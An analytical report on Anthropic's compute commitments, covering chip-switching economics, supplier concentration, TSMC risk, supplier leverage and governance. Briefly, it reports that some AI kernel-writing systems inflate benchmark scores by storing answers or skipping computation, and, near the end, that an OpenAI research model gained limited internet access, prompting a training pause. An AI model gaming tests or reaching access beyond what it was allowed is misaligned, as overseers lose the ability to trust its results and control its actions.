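In a May 2026 interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that the company uses Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs interchangeably to develop models and to serve its own staff and customers. It gives each generation of chip the work that suits it best. Anthropic also builds its own compilers and works with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design unit, to influence future versions of Trainium.

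Matching work to chips can save money even if one chip is better at everything. Suppose chip A trains a model twice as fast as chip B but serves customers only 10% faster. A lab that has both should generally train on A and serve on B, because A's advantage is much greater in training.

The software can send work only to chips that already run Anthropic's models well, so engineers have to port and test the models first. The filing already lists AMD GPUs, although the large AMD racks that Anthropic has agreed to buy won't start to arrive until 2027. Anthropic was probably either using older AMD chips in 2026 or preparing its software in advance.

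Anthropic started this work early. Soon after Anthropic was founded in 2021, Annapurna lent Anthropic researchers a first-generation Trainium chip for a weekend. Gadi Hutt of Annapurna recalled in Semafor's *Amazon’s Trainium chips to be tested by Anthropic* that one of them found a compiler flaw that was slowing the chip down. Rao thought Anthropic first used TPUs at scale with the third generation, when others considered it "crazy" not to use GPUs.

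Rao believes Anthropic uses compute more efficiently than any other frontier lab, which is hard to check because the labs don't publish comparable figures. It is clearer that a new competitor couldn't quickly copy several years of work on compilers and kernels, even if it could afford the same chips.

### When switching pays

A lab saves money by switching if:

s × V > C + D

Here s is the saving per unit of compute, V is the amount of compute the lab will use on the new chips, C is the cost of porting and D is the cost of delay. The saving has to reflect the work a chip does as well as its price. If the old chip costs p₁ an hour, the new one costs p₂, and the new one does a fraction r of the old one's work, then:

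s = p₁ − p₂ / r

Suppose a lab pays $2.00 an hour for its current accelerators and can rent a rival's for $1.40. With newly ported software, the rival's chips do 80% as much work per hour, so work that used to cost $2.00 would cost $1.75. If better kernels raised the figure to 87.5%, the cost would fall to $1.60, and the saving would grow from $0.25 to $0.40. If the figure were only 70%, the work would still cost $2.00.

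The lab needs as much computing as 100,000 of its current accelerators provide in a year, or 876 million accelerator-hours. If it saves $0.40 on each hour, it saves about $350 million. Suppose porting takes 100 engineers a year at $1 million each, plus $20 million of compute for testing, and delays a new product, which costs $150 million in lost profit. The total cost is $270 million, so the lab comes out $80 million ahead. With the less efficient kernels, it would save only $219 million, less than the cost of porting, so it should keep using its current chips.

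The lab breaks even at 675 million hours, or about 77,000 accelerators running for a year. A start-up with 1,000 accelerators would save only $3.5 million. It would lose money even if five engineers could port its software for $5 million and there were no costs from delay.

This helps explain why the largest buyers do most of the porting. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, a 5% saving on compute would be about $500 million a quarter, enough to pay 2,000 engineers $1 million a year each.

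The formula leaves out any minimum payment a lab still owes its old supplier, which may mean the lab saves nothing by leaving. If the lab keeps using both kinds of chip, it also has to maintain two versions of its software, and C should include that cost.

Switching can be worth far more than the formula gives during a shortage, because the lab may have no other way to get more chips. The gain is then the profit from the extra capacity rather than the difference in price. At Anthropic's two-to-one ratio of revenue to compute spending in the second quarter of 2026, and ignoring other costs, a lab that spent $1.60 on extra computing would gain about $1.60, four times the saving in the example.

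### Whether switching is getting cheaper

The best evidence that switching chips is getting easier comes from PyTorch's support for other chips. PyTorch/XLA, the older way to use PyTorch on TPUs, required every chip to run the same program, so developers had to remove even small exceptions, such as extra record-keeping on one chip. Google started work on a replacement, TorchTPU, in mid-2025, according to PyTorchKR's *TorchTPU를 소개합니다* (2026), and Meta's PyTorch team later joined the project. Its code became public on October 20, 2026, the day Simpson presented it to PyTorch users in *Introducing TorchTPU* (2026).

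Google wants developers to be able to replace the word "cuda" with "tpu" and leave the rest of their code unchanged. Its slides for a 2026 PyTorch conference in Paris, *TorchTPU* (2026), still described this as a future goal. Some models may still need a different design or custom kernels to get the most from a TPU, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026). Amazon opened a public test of similar software for its Trainium chips at about the time Google released TorchTPU.

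Google's own results are promising but come from much easier conditions than a frontier lab faces. Google has tested training on up to 8,000 Ironwood TPUs and reached up to 52% of the chips' theoretical maximum speed with Qwen3-8B, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). That percentage is high, but the model has only about eight billion weights, and Basile and colleagues describe clusters on the order of 100,000 chips as the scale that software now has to support. Google also reports that the Indian company Zenteiq.ai more than quadrupled the speed at which it serves models, though a gain that large may partly reflect a poorly tuned earlier setup.

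Developers have published many ports of large models, mostly for serving. LMSYS (2026) reports that by July 2026 the open-source serving program SGLang could run versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, Grok and several other model families on TPUs. The developers of vLLM, a similar program, report that it can run PyTorch models on TPUs without further changes to the models' code. A company that wants to serve one of these models can now reuse work it would once have had to do itself. Perloff reports in *Amazon’s Nvidia Alternative Starts Winning Over AI Developers* that better software has also led smaller developers to consider moving more work to Trainium.

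These tools mostly help with the upper layers. SemiAnalysis notes that kernels for TorchTPU remain specific to TPUs, although developers can reuse those they wrote for Google's earlier software. Researchers are also trying to reduce the work of writing kernels by getting AI models to do it.

AI models have quickly become better at writing kernels. When Ouyang and colleagues introduced the KernelBench test in early 2025, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks. *LLM4LLM* (2026) compares several newer systems on KernelBench's second level, where each task combines a few operations. One system, CUDA-L1, wrote correct kernels for every task on Nvidia's A100 and beat PyTorch's speed on 98% of them.

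Such scores can exaggerate the practical gain because they usually measure speed against PyTorch's "eager" mode, which runs operations one by one and is slower than the code a serious production team would use. Extreme results can also skew the average. KernelBlaster, another system in the comparison, averaged a speed-up of 10.2 times, but its geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme results, was only 2.6. Some AI systems also inflate their scores by storing the expected answers or skipping the calculation.

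A faster kernel may also do little to speed up the whole model. If an operation takes up 20% of the running time, doubling its speed shortens the total by only 10%. *KForge* (2026) addresses this by testing AI-written kernels inside complete models, and covers four accelerators and six programming models. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) similarly connects kernel testing to use in real serving systems.

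AI-written kernels won't necessarily weaken Nvidia's position, because they can make CUDA programs faster and cheaper too. Models have also had far more public code to learn from in CUDA than in Pallas or NKI. Nvidia's rivals gain most if AI becomes nearly as good at writing code for their chips as it is for Nvidia's, since they have more software left to write. AMD is betting on this with its agreement to use Claude in developing its software.

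Labs will still have to test kernels written by AI. A kernel that fails for a few batch sizes could pass a benchmark that tries only one size. Anthropic's engineers needed weeks to deal with a fault of that kind in 2025.

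## How concentrated a lab's chip supply is, and what all the suppliers share

Anthropic's software lets it choose among several kinds of accelerator, and it has split its largest disclosed commitments fairly evenly among three chip designers. By value, a little under half are for TPUs, about a third for Nvidia GPUs and a fifth for Trainium. But TSMC manufactures nearly all of these chips, and the three designers compete for the same packaging capacity and memory.

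### Concentration by chip designer

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage shares, so a single supplier gives the maximum of 10,000. In an example from the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, four firms with shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% give 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. US competition agencies consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

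The table applies the index to Anthropic's five largest contracts for computing capacity. The three cloud minimums come from the November 2, 2026 filing, and the other two amounts come from the October 26 version.

| Chip | Contracts | Amount | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | Google minimum ($121.3 billion) and Broadcom lease ($125.2 billion) | $246.5 billion | 47.2% | 2,231 |
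| Nvidia GPU | Microsoft minimum ($44.9 billion) and SpaceXAI maximum ($120.5 billion) | $165.4 billion | 31.7% | 1,004 |
| Trainium | Amazon minimum | $110.0 billion | 21.1% | 444 |
| Total | | $521.9 billion | 100% | 3,679 |

Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score, which is about 2.7 for Anthropic. Its HHI of roughly 3,700 is about twice the agencies' threshold of 1,800, but they designed that threshold for whole markets, and a buyer would need at least six equal suppliers to get below it. The lowest possible HHI with three suppliers is 3,333, so Anthropic is close to an even split among its three chip designers.

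Anthropic looks more diversified if the same contracts are grouped by the company it pays, with five suppliers and an HHI of about 2,200. Having both Microsoft and SpaceXAI as suppliers helps if one finishes a data centre late, but a flaw in Nvidia's GPUs could affect both.

### How much the assumptions matter

The calculation adds amounts that are not fully comparable: the maximum value of a cancellable SpaceXAI contract, a Broadcom lease that covers only equipment, and minimum cloud commitments that also pay for buildings and power. The contracts run for three to ten years. The calculation also counts the entire Amazon minimum as Trainium, although Amazon's cloud rents out Nvidia GPUs too.

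The next table changes one assumption at a time. The $20 billion for AMD is the total in the September draft minus the amounts for the other five partners.

| Change | TPU | Nvidia GPU | Trainium | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 32% | 21% | 3,700 |
| Count only about $22 billion for SpaceXAI, as if Anthropic left in 2027 | 58% | 16% | 26% | 4,300 |
| Add the TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, at $137.5 billion | 58% | 25% | 17% | 4,300 |
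| Add Nscale and Lambda, at $85.9 billion | 41% | 41% | 18% | 3,700 |
| Add AMD, at $20 billion (a 4% share) | 45% | 31% | 20% | 3,400 |
| Count half of each cloud contract, as a rough allowance for buildings and power | 57% | 26% | 17% | 4,200 |
| Compare average yearly payments instead of totals | 43% | 45% | 11% | 4,100 |

The HHI stays between 3,400 and 4,300 under any of these assumptions, so Anthropic depends mainly on three designers. Which of the three matters most is less certain. Google's TPUs lead by a wide margin if Anthropic drops SpaceXAI, while Nvidia leads narrowly if the neocloud contracts go through.

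Anthropic may not receive all the capacity it has contracted. Lambda, which Nvidia backs, missed a deadline for its data centre, which gave Anthropic the right to cancel $34.9 billion of their contract. Anthropic had no plans to do so at the time, 金融界 reported in *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026). Nscale's capacity will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and should be ready by late 2027, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026).

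The same report put Anthropic's new commitments to Microsoft and Google in the November 10 filing at about $10 billion. The HHI would remain about 3,700 whichever company received the money. Some smaller contracts are also missing from the calculation. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found that the cloud company Akamai's filings include an $11.6 billion contract that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name.

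Anthropic can still change its mix of chips. Global Data Center Hub points out that the company secures buildings early and postpones larger decisions about accelerators, so it could fill some of its leased halls with whichever chips look best when the halls are finished.

### OpenAI and the wider market

OpenAI's current supply is much more concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says the company mainly uses Nvidia chips, mostly rented on long contracts. If Nvidia supplied 90% of OpenAI's chips, the HHI would be at least 8,100.

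OpenAI's plans are more varied. If it took the 10 gigawatts announced with Broadcom, the six from AMD and between five and 20 from Nvidia, its HHI would be roughly 3,500 to 4,100, similar to Anthropic's. Smaller orders from other designers would lower it somewhat. But these are announcements rather than minimum purchases, and gigawatts aren't directly comparable with dollars. Because OpenAI's existing chips will stay in use for years, its actual mix of chips will change slowly.

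Nvidia's chips made up more than 60% of the world's AI compute in January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Google's TPUs came second, and those that Google itself owned made up about 19% of the total. Amazon, AMD, Huawei and smaller designers accounted for most of the rest. These shares imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, of a little above 4,000.

Anthropic's commitments are therefore slightly less concentrated than the world's stock of accelerators, and they rely on Nvidia about half as much. The comparison is rough because most designers don't disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from revenue and other evidence, often with considerable uncertainty.

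### One foundry behind the designs

Supply is much more concentrated when measured by manufacturer. Nvidia, AMD and Google all use TSMC for their main accelerators. Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025) noted that Amazon didn't name a manufacturer when it presented its three-nanometre Trainium3 in December 2025. TSMC makes most of the world's three-nanometre chips, so it very probably makes Trainium3 too. If TSMC makes 95% of the accelerators Anthropic has ordered, the HHI by foundry is above 9,000.

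TSMC earned about 70% of all foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2025, according to the research firm TrendForce. Its share of the most advanced chips is higher, commonly estimated at around 90%. Most of that production is in Taiwan, which China claims and has not ruled out taking by force, as Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out.

An accelerator also needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's main process, CoWoS, places both on a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than a circuit board. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in October 2024 that the company had more than doubled its advanced packaging capacity in a year and would probably double it again in 2025, but that this still wouldn't be enough.

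In mid-2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that chip designers would need about a million wafers of CoWoS packaging in 2026, with Nvidia accounting for about 60%, Broadcom for 15% and AMD for 11%. When packaging is the bottleneck, TSMC can package more TPUs only by packaging fewer other chips, so a lab that wants to switch from GPUs to TPUs depends on how much capacity Google and Broadcom have reserved. Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments to its suppliers put it in a strong position to secure capacity.

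High-bandwidth memory is less concentrated. Counterpoint Research estimated that SK Hynix had 62% of shipments in the second quarter of 2025, Micron 21% and Samsung 17%, which gives an HHI of about 4,600. Samsung's share has probably recovered since then. All three make the memory in East Asia (South Korea, Taiwan and Japan), according to the newsletter Memorandum.

Relying on three memory makers is safer than relying on one foundry only if the other two have spare capacity when one fails, and in 2026 they had little. The technology site Tech Jacks Solutions described their memory as the current constraint on AI hardware. All three companies invested in Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, and Anthropic called them "strategic infrastructure partners". This suggests that Anthropic wanted closer ties with the companies that make its suppliers' components, but they have announced no guaranteed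 supply of memory in return.

### Why several designs can fail together

A lab that uses several chip designs is well protected if one of them has a problem or its designer raises prices. In 2024, for example, a design flaw in Nvidia's Blackwell chips reduced the number of usable chips per wafer and delayed shipments, but a lab whose software also ran on TPUs had an alternative.

Suppose each design has a 5% chance in a given year of a fault that stops deliveries, and that these faults are independent. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that a disaster stops the foundry that makes all the designs. If p is the chance of a design fault, q the chance of a foundry stoppage and n the number of designs, the chance that the lab receives no new chips is:

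P = q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

The chance is 6.9% with one design, about 2.2% with two and 2.0% with four. Adding more would make almost no difference, because all the designs share the same foundry risk.

If the lab instead gets two of its four designs from one foundry and two from another, and the foundries' risks are independent, the chance of losing all deliveries falls to about 0.05%, one fortieth of the previous figure. The lab would have a higher chance, about 4.4%, of losing deliveries from exactly one foundry, but it would still have the other half of its supply. The foundries would need to be far apart, since a second factory in the same earthquake zone adds much less protection.

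The realistic risks are partial disruptions. Different accelerators use different TSMC processes. AMD's MI450 uses a two-nanometre process, while Nvidia's Vera Rubin uses a three-nanometre one, so a problem on one production line could leave the other unaffected. A packaging shortage would usually delay some chips rather than stop them all, and a lab supplied by several designers is less exposed to delays at any one of them. It would still be affected by a shortage that delayed every designer's chips.

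A price rise at TSMC would affect every designer too, but it would matter less than a shortage. At Nvidia's gross margin, costs are only about a quarter of the price. If TSMC's charges made up half of those costs, a 20% increase in them would add about 2.5% to the price, assuming Nvidia passed it on in full. The effect would be larger for designers with lower margins.

### What a stoppage would do to a lab

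The news site Forkast describes Anthropic's range of suppliers as a way to ensure that no single geopolitical or supply-chain failure can stop it serving customers. That is plausible in the short run, because chips already installed in American data centres would keep working if Taiwan stopped exporting, but Anthropic's capacity would stop growing. If Anthropic had planned to quadruple its computing power in a year, in line with the past growth in its compute spending, a one-year halt in deliveries would leave it with a quarter of the planned amount.

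Other labs would face the same halt, so Anthropic wouldn't necessarily fall behind them. But existing capacity would become much more valuable, which would give SpaceXAI a reason to cancel its agreements and take its chips back.

Earthquakes have so far caused only short interruptions. After an earthquake in April 2024, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, TSMC reported that more than 70% of its factory equipment was working again within ten hours. It estimated that another earthquake, in January 2025, caused losses of about NT$5.3 billion (roughly $160 million). A stronger earthquake closer to its main factories could do far more damage.

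A blockade could last much longer. Taiwan imports more than 90% of its energy and in 2025 stored only enough liquefied natural gas for about two weeks, so even undamaged factories might have to stop. Nobody can give a reliable probability for a blockade, so the 2% in the example is only an illustration.

### Factories outside Taiwan

TSMC has made the most progress towards a second source, with its factories in Arizona. The first began high-volume production of four-nanometre chips in late 2024, and Nvidia presented the first Blackwell wafer from the site in October 2025. TSMC planned to start three-nanometre production at the second factory in 2027. Its full plan, announced in March 2025, is to invest $165 billion in the site, which includes building six factories and two packaging plants.

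Packaging is the weak point, because in 2025 Blackwell wafers made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. A blockade of Taiwan would have held up those chips as well. The packaging company Amkor began building a plant in Arizona in October 2025 and expected to start production in early 2028. SK Hynix planned to open a plant in Indiana for packaging high-bandwidth memory, also in 2028.

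These plants would reduce the danger from an earthquake or a blockade, but TSMC would still decide how much capacity to build and who gets it. TSMC also has reason to build cautiously, because it pays for any factories that sit empty, while much of the harm from a shortage falls on the cloud providers and labs that can't get chips.

Intel and Samsung could provide more independence. Amazon agreed in 2024 to have Intel make a chip for its AI systems on 18A, Intel's most advanced process, which entered high-volume production in Arizona in 2025. But when Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion in Intel, the companies planned to develop processors together and did not announce that Intel would manufacture Nvidia's GPUs.

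Samsung has a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI6 chip, and Meta and AMD have shown interest in its two-nanometre process, according to Forkast. Samsung's main difficulty is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Samsung's yield is significantly lower than TSMC's. If Samsung's yield were 50% and TSMC's 75%, Samsung would need one and a half times as many wafers to make the same number of working chips of the same size.

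Anthropic has considered having Samsung manufacture a custom chip for it. In June 2026 it hired Clive Chan, who had worked on OpenAI's custom chip. A custom chip made by TSMC would give Anthropic more control over what the chip does, but as Memorandum points out, it would still need wafers, packaging and memory from the same constrained suppliers. A Samsung chip would be a more useful addition, because Samsung can make both the processor and the memory and package them together. The Samsung chip would probably take several years to reach large volumes, and until then Anthropic's growth will depend mainly on TSMC.

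## What suppliers can do to a lab, and what protects its independence

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, but they also invest in it, sell Claude and compete with it, as Rijo notes in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026). Any of them could put a lot of pressure on Anthropic, though there is no public evidence that one has. OpenAI's years with Microsoft better illustrate such pressure.

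### Ways to put pressure on a lab

| What a supplier could do | Its rights under the contracts | What Anthropic told investors | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve its own AI teams first | Any supplier can refuse new orders; SpaceXAI can also cancel on 90 days' notice | Suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini) | Microsoft has put its own products ahead of cloud customers; none known against Anthropic |
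| Raise prices | Suppliers can ask what they like for new capacity | Broadcom's pricing could limit how much Anthropic can buy (Dina) | Anthropic paid much more for short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Learn the lab's plans | Suppliers see Anthropic's orders and its usage of their machines | What they learn "could inform their competitive strategies" (Forlini) | None known |
| Withhold finance | Google can defer money if revenue falls short; Amazon and AMD pay at milestones | The money is conditional | Google and AMD paid $12.5 billion early, when Anthropic went public (Zinner) |
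| Call a default | Certain defaults make much of the TPU lease due at once | Broadcom's notes would then be of limited use (Dina) | None known |

Suppliers have much more power over the capacity Anthropic will want next than over the capacity it has already reserved. Google and Amazon have signed contracts for years ahead, and if they deliver late, they get paid late. But Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has contracted, and no supplier has to sell it the extra compute.

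SpaceXAI is the exception, because it can take back capacity that Anthropic is already using. At full delivery, the bill is about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in an average month of the third quarter. SpaceXAI can first give notice in January 2027. Cape Fear Advisors point out that this is about nine months before Anthropic expects to start paying for most of its conditional capacity. If SpaceXAI wanted the chips to train Grok, or wanted a higher price, Anthropic would struggle to replace them all in time.

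Microsoft has been unusually open about who gets its chips first in a shortage. In January 2026, its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that new accelerators went first to Microsoft's own products, such as its Copilot assistants, and to its research teams, with the remainder going to Azure customers. She estimated that Azure's growth would have exceeded 40% if it had received all the chips that came online in the previous two quarters. Customers with firm reservations were probably less affected than those asking for more capacity.

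Amazon raised its price for some short-term GPU reservations by about 15% the same month. Shortages raise prices even when no supplier is trying to harm a customer, so a price increase alone is poor evidence that a supplier is putting pressure on a customer.

In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the programming start-up Windsurf, Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at short notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and also mentioned a shortage of compute. Google or Amazon could one day cite the same two reasons for limiting Anthropic's access to their compute.

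Suppliers also learn a good deal about a lab's plans and sales. Anthropic usually reserves capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so when it orders one very large cluster, a supplier that competes with it learns early how big a training run it could be planning. Cloud providers that resell Claude can see which customers buy it and how quickly their usage grows. Confidentiality terms normally forbid a supplier to pass such information to its own AI developers, but the lab can't easily check. Some of this information has become less sensitive since October 2026, because Anthropic's public filing gives the size and length of its main contracts.

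Since the offering, suppliers have had little power to hurt Anthropic by withholding finance, even counting AMD's remaining $2.5 billion and the money Google and Amazon still offer. Declaring a default could do far more damage, but suppliers could do that only if Anthropic had already failed to pay or meet its other obligations.

### How Microsoft used and gave up its exclusivity over OpenAI

From July 2019, OpenAI relied on Microsoft as its only cloud provider. The arrangement suited both companies at first, since few other companies would have built a supercomputer for a lab with hardly any revenue. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a further investment, which news reports put at $10 billion. It remained the exclusive cloud provider for all of OpenAI's research and products.

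In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and told Microsoft only minutes before it told the public. Microsoft had no board seat or vote, but it had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the chips to run it. Semafor reported at the time that Microsoft also had not yet delivered most of its new investment in OpenAI, much of which was in cloud credits.

Within three days of Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, Microsoft had offered jobs to him and to any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff threatened to accept. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

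The employees' loyalty to Altman probably mattered more than anything in Microsoft's contracts. But their threat to leave was credible largely because Microsoft could give them both the computing power and the legal right to keep working on the same models. Microsoft, a supplier with no vote on the board, had helped reverse the decision to fire Altman.

Exclusivity also meant that OpenAI could grow only as fast as Microsoft was willing to build. In June 2024, Microsoft agreed to an exception that let OpenAI use Oracle's data centres. In October, *The New York Times* reported that some OpenAI employees still complained of too little computing power and said Microsoft would be to blame if another company reached human-level AI first.

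In January 2025, on the day OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI could now buy elsewhere if Microsoft turned the business down. This was still a strong right, because a rival cloud provider could spend months negotiating with OpenAI and then lose the contract to Microsoft.

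OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement again that year, this time to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The talks dragged on for months, and if OpenAI didn't finish restructuring by the end of 2025, SoftBank could cut the funding round it was leading from $40 billion to $20 billion.

Microsoft and OpenAI settled in October 2025. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal and kept a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion. It also got the right to use OpenAI's technology until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Six days later, OpenAI announced its $38 billion agreement with Amazon.

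In effect, OpenAI gained the freedom to use other suppliers by placing a very large order with Microsoft. Microsoft might have demanded more if it had wanted to keep the exclusivity, but by then OpenAI was asking for more capacity than Microsoft seemed willing to finance for one customer. Anthropic has never depended on one cloud provider to the same degree, because both Google and Amazon have backed it since 2023.

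### Votes, ownership caps and the Trust

Anthropic's share structure can keep suppliers from choosing directors, but it could not have stopped Microsoft from offering jobs to a lab's staff.

Amazon, Google and the other strategic partners hold Class N shares. According to Anthropic, these have the same claim on profits as ordinary Class A shares but no vote, except where the law requires one. Zinner reports that after the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%. Neither could use those shares to vote on a director.

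Non-voting shares have a drawback for outside investors. Cape Fear Advisors found that the sections of Anthropic's prospectus on major shareholders and related parties cover holders of voting shares. Those sections therefore leave out Anthropic's largest supplier relationships, although the prospectus describes many of their terms elsewhere.

The ownership caps are a much weaker protection. Anthropic's agreements limit Amazon to 12% and Google to 14.99%, but each company can waive its own limit. Amazon's stake is already 14.6%, so either Amazon has partly waived its cap or the contract measures ownership differently from the prospectus, perhaps by counting shares that haven't been issued yet. If Amazon converted all its remaining notes, its stake would reach 23.8%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

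If an investor can lift the cap on its own stake whenever it likes, the cap was probably written for the investor's benefit. It may help Amazon and Google avoid the extra accounting and regulatory duties that can come with a larger stake. It doesn't limit how much money they can put in, since they can lend whatever exceeds the cap.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust offers stronger protection. Anthropic created it to help keep the company to its public mission, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Since February 2026, the Trust has had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. It has places for five trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic published its final prospectus. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. No matter how many shares a supplier buys, it gets no vote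 on who becomes a trustee.

A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. The percentage is fixed, so issuing new shares can't dilute it. Even if every Class A shareholder supported a supplier's takeover bid, the founders could vote it down.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its mission and the people it affects alongside shareholders' returns. This makes it easier for them to refuse a demand that a supplier makes as an investor, but Anthropic must still pay what it owes that supplier under contract.

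The Trust and the founders can also disagree. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders could overrule the Trust if the employees backed them. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. If he is right, Anthropic's independence from its suppliers is fairly secure, but its commitment to safety depends heavily on its seven founders.

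None of these arrangements affects what chips cost or who gets them first. A board that no supplier controls can still accept a supplier's terms because the lab would otherwise have no chips, and a government can put pressure on a lab through its suppliers without owning any shares.

### Suppliers that depend on Anthropic

Anthropic's best protection against some suppliers is the size of its own orders. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of its supply commitments with each supplier's revenue:

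| Supplier | Yearly value of Anthropic's commitment, relative to the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Nscale | About 23 times |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

These ratios somewhat overstate the suppliers' dependence on Anthropic, because they compare mostly future payments with revenue that is growing. How the suppliers rank is more informative. The three large cloud providers could lose Anthropic's business without much damage to their sales, but each of the other four would find it very hard to replace.

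In its accounts for the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX attributed 34.5% of its revenue, or about $5.0 billion, to "Customer B", which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, which would be about half of SpaceX's total revenue if its other revenue stayed the same.

Either company could therefore hurt the other badly by giving 90 days' notice, and which one is more exposed depends on the chip market. In a shortage, SpaceXAI would have the advantage, because it could rent the chips to someone else or use them itself while Anthropic searched for new ones. In a glut, Anthropic could switch to a cheaper supplier, leaving SpaceXAI with idle data centres.

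Broadcom is in a more awkward position because Anthropic should be its largest compute customer in 2027 and it also supports much of the debt on Anthropic's chips. If Broadcom pressured Anthropic into default, it might have to cover the lenders' losses. That makes Broadcom unlikely to call a default over a minor breach, but it could still charge a high price for the next generation of chips.

Nscale depends on Anthropic so heavily that it has hardly any leverage, but it may not be able to deliver. In the November amendment, Anthropic added a warning that some suppliers rely on outside financing to buy chips, and that without this financing their capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Elon Musk wrote on October 25 that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies whose revenue came only from AI data centres. Musk has an interest in that view, since SpaceXAI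 competes with the neoclouds for Anthropic's business. If he is right, though, Anthropic could lose the suppliers that depend on it most and have to rely more on those with the most power over it.

Amazon's 1.5% figure excludes its investment in Anthropic. At the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and notes at $238.7 billion, about a third of Amazon's 2025 revenue.

### Whether compute bills push Anthropic to release models

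Anthropic has to pay its suppliers whether or not it has a new model to sell. The worry is that a lab in this position can't afford to hold back a model it considers unsafe. Kahn quotes Anthropic telling investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments, which lends this worry some support.

But Anthropic could pay its bills for more than 22 months without releasing anything, even if it had no revenue. It had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments on September 30, 2026, and $70.7 billion due over the next 12 months, or about $5.9 billion a month. This estimate assumes that it has no other costs and that the bills don't grow.

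A more realistic estimate is slightly higher. With no revenue, Anthropic's money would last about 25 months from the end of September 2026. The November share sales brought the total to about $249 billion. Anthropic's costs other than compute are about $1.9 billion a month, and its contracted compute payments rise to an average of nearly $10 billion a month after the first year.

Holding back one model would cost much less, because customers would keep paying for the existing ones. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 20% a quarter, and revenue would otherwise stay at the third quarter's $17 billion. A six-month delay would then cost about $11 billion in sales, less than 5% of the $249 billion.

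Fixed compute bills make a delay only slightly more expensive. Kahn reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. If Anthropic paid only for the capacity it used, a delay would cost it about 85 cents for each dollar of lost sales. With fixed bills, it loses the whole dollar. This overstates the difference, because Anthropic could use the spare chips for research, which already takes up most of its compute.

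A pause in training, by contrast, can leave the research chips idle. If two thirds of Anthropic's compute had stood idle for 11 days, the waste would have been about $0.8 billion at the third quarter's rate of spending, which Anthropic could easily afford.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

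OpenAI had about $750 billion of compute commitments at the time, so bills on this scale don't make it impossible to stop. The two decisions are much weaker evidence about a long delay, because the pause lasted less than two weeks and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A badly behaved model can also drive away customers and bring lawsuits, so shelving it may have been both the safe and the profitable choice.

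The pressure would be greater if a lab held back for a year or more. Most of Anthropic's business customers can leave with little or no notice, and they might leave if its models fell a generation behind. If revenue then missed the targets, Google could defer its remaining $10 billion. This is the only known financing term that would let a supplier directly penalise Anthropic for slow sales, and the penalty would be small compared with the revenue Anthropic would lose.

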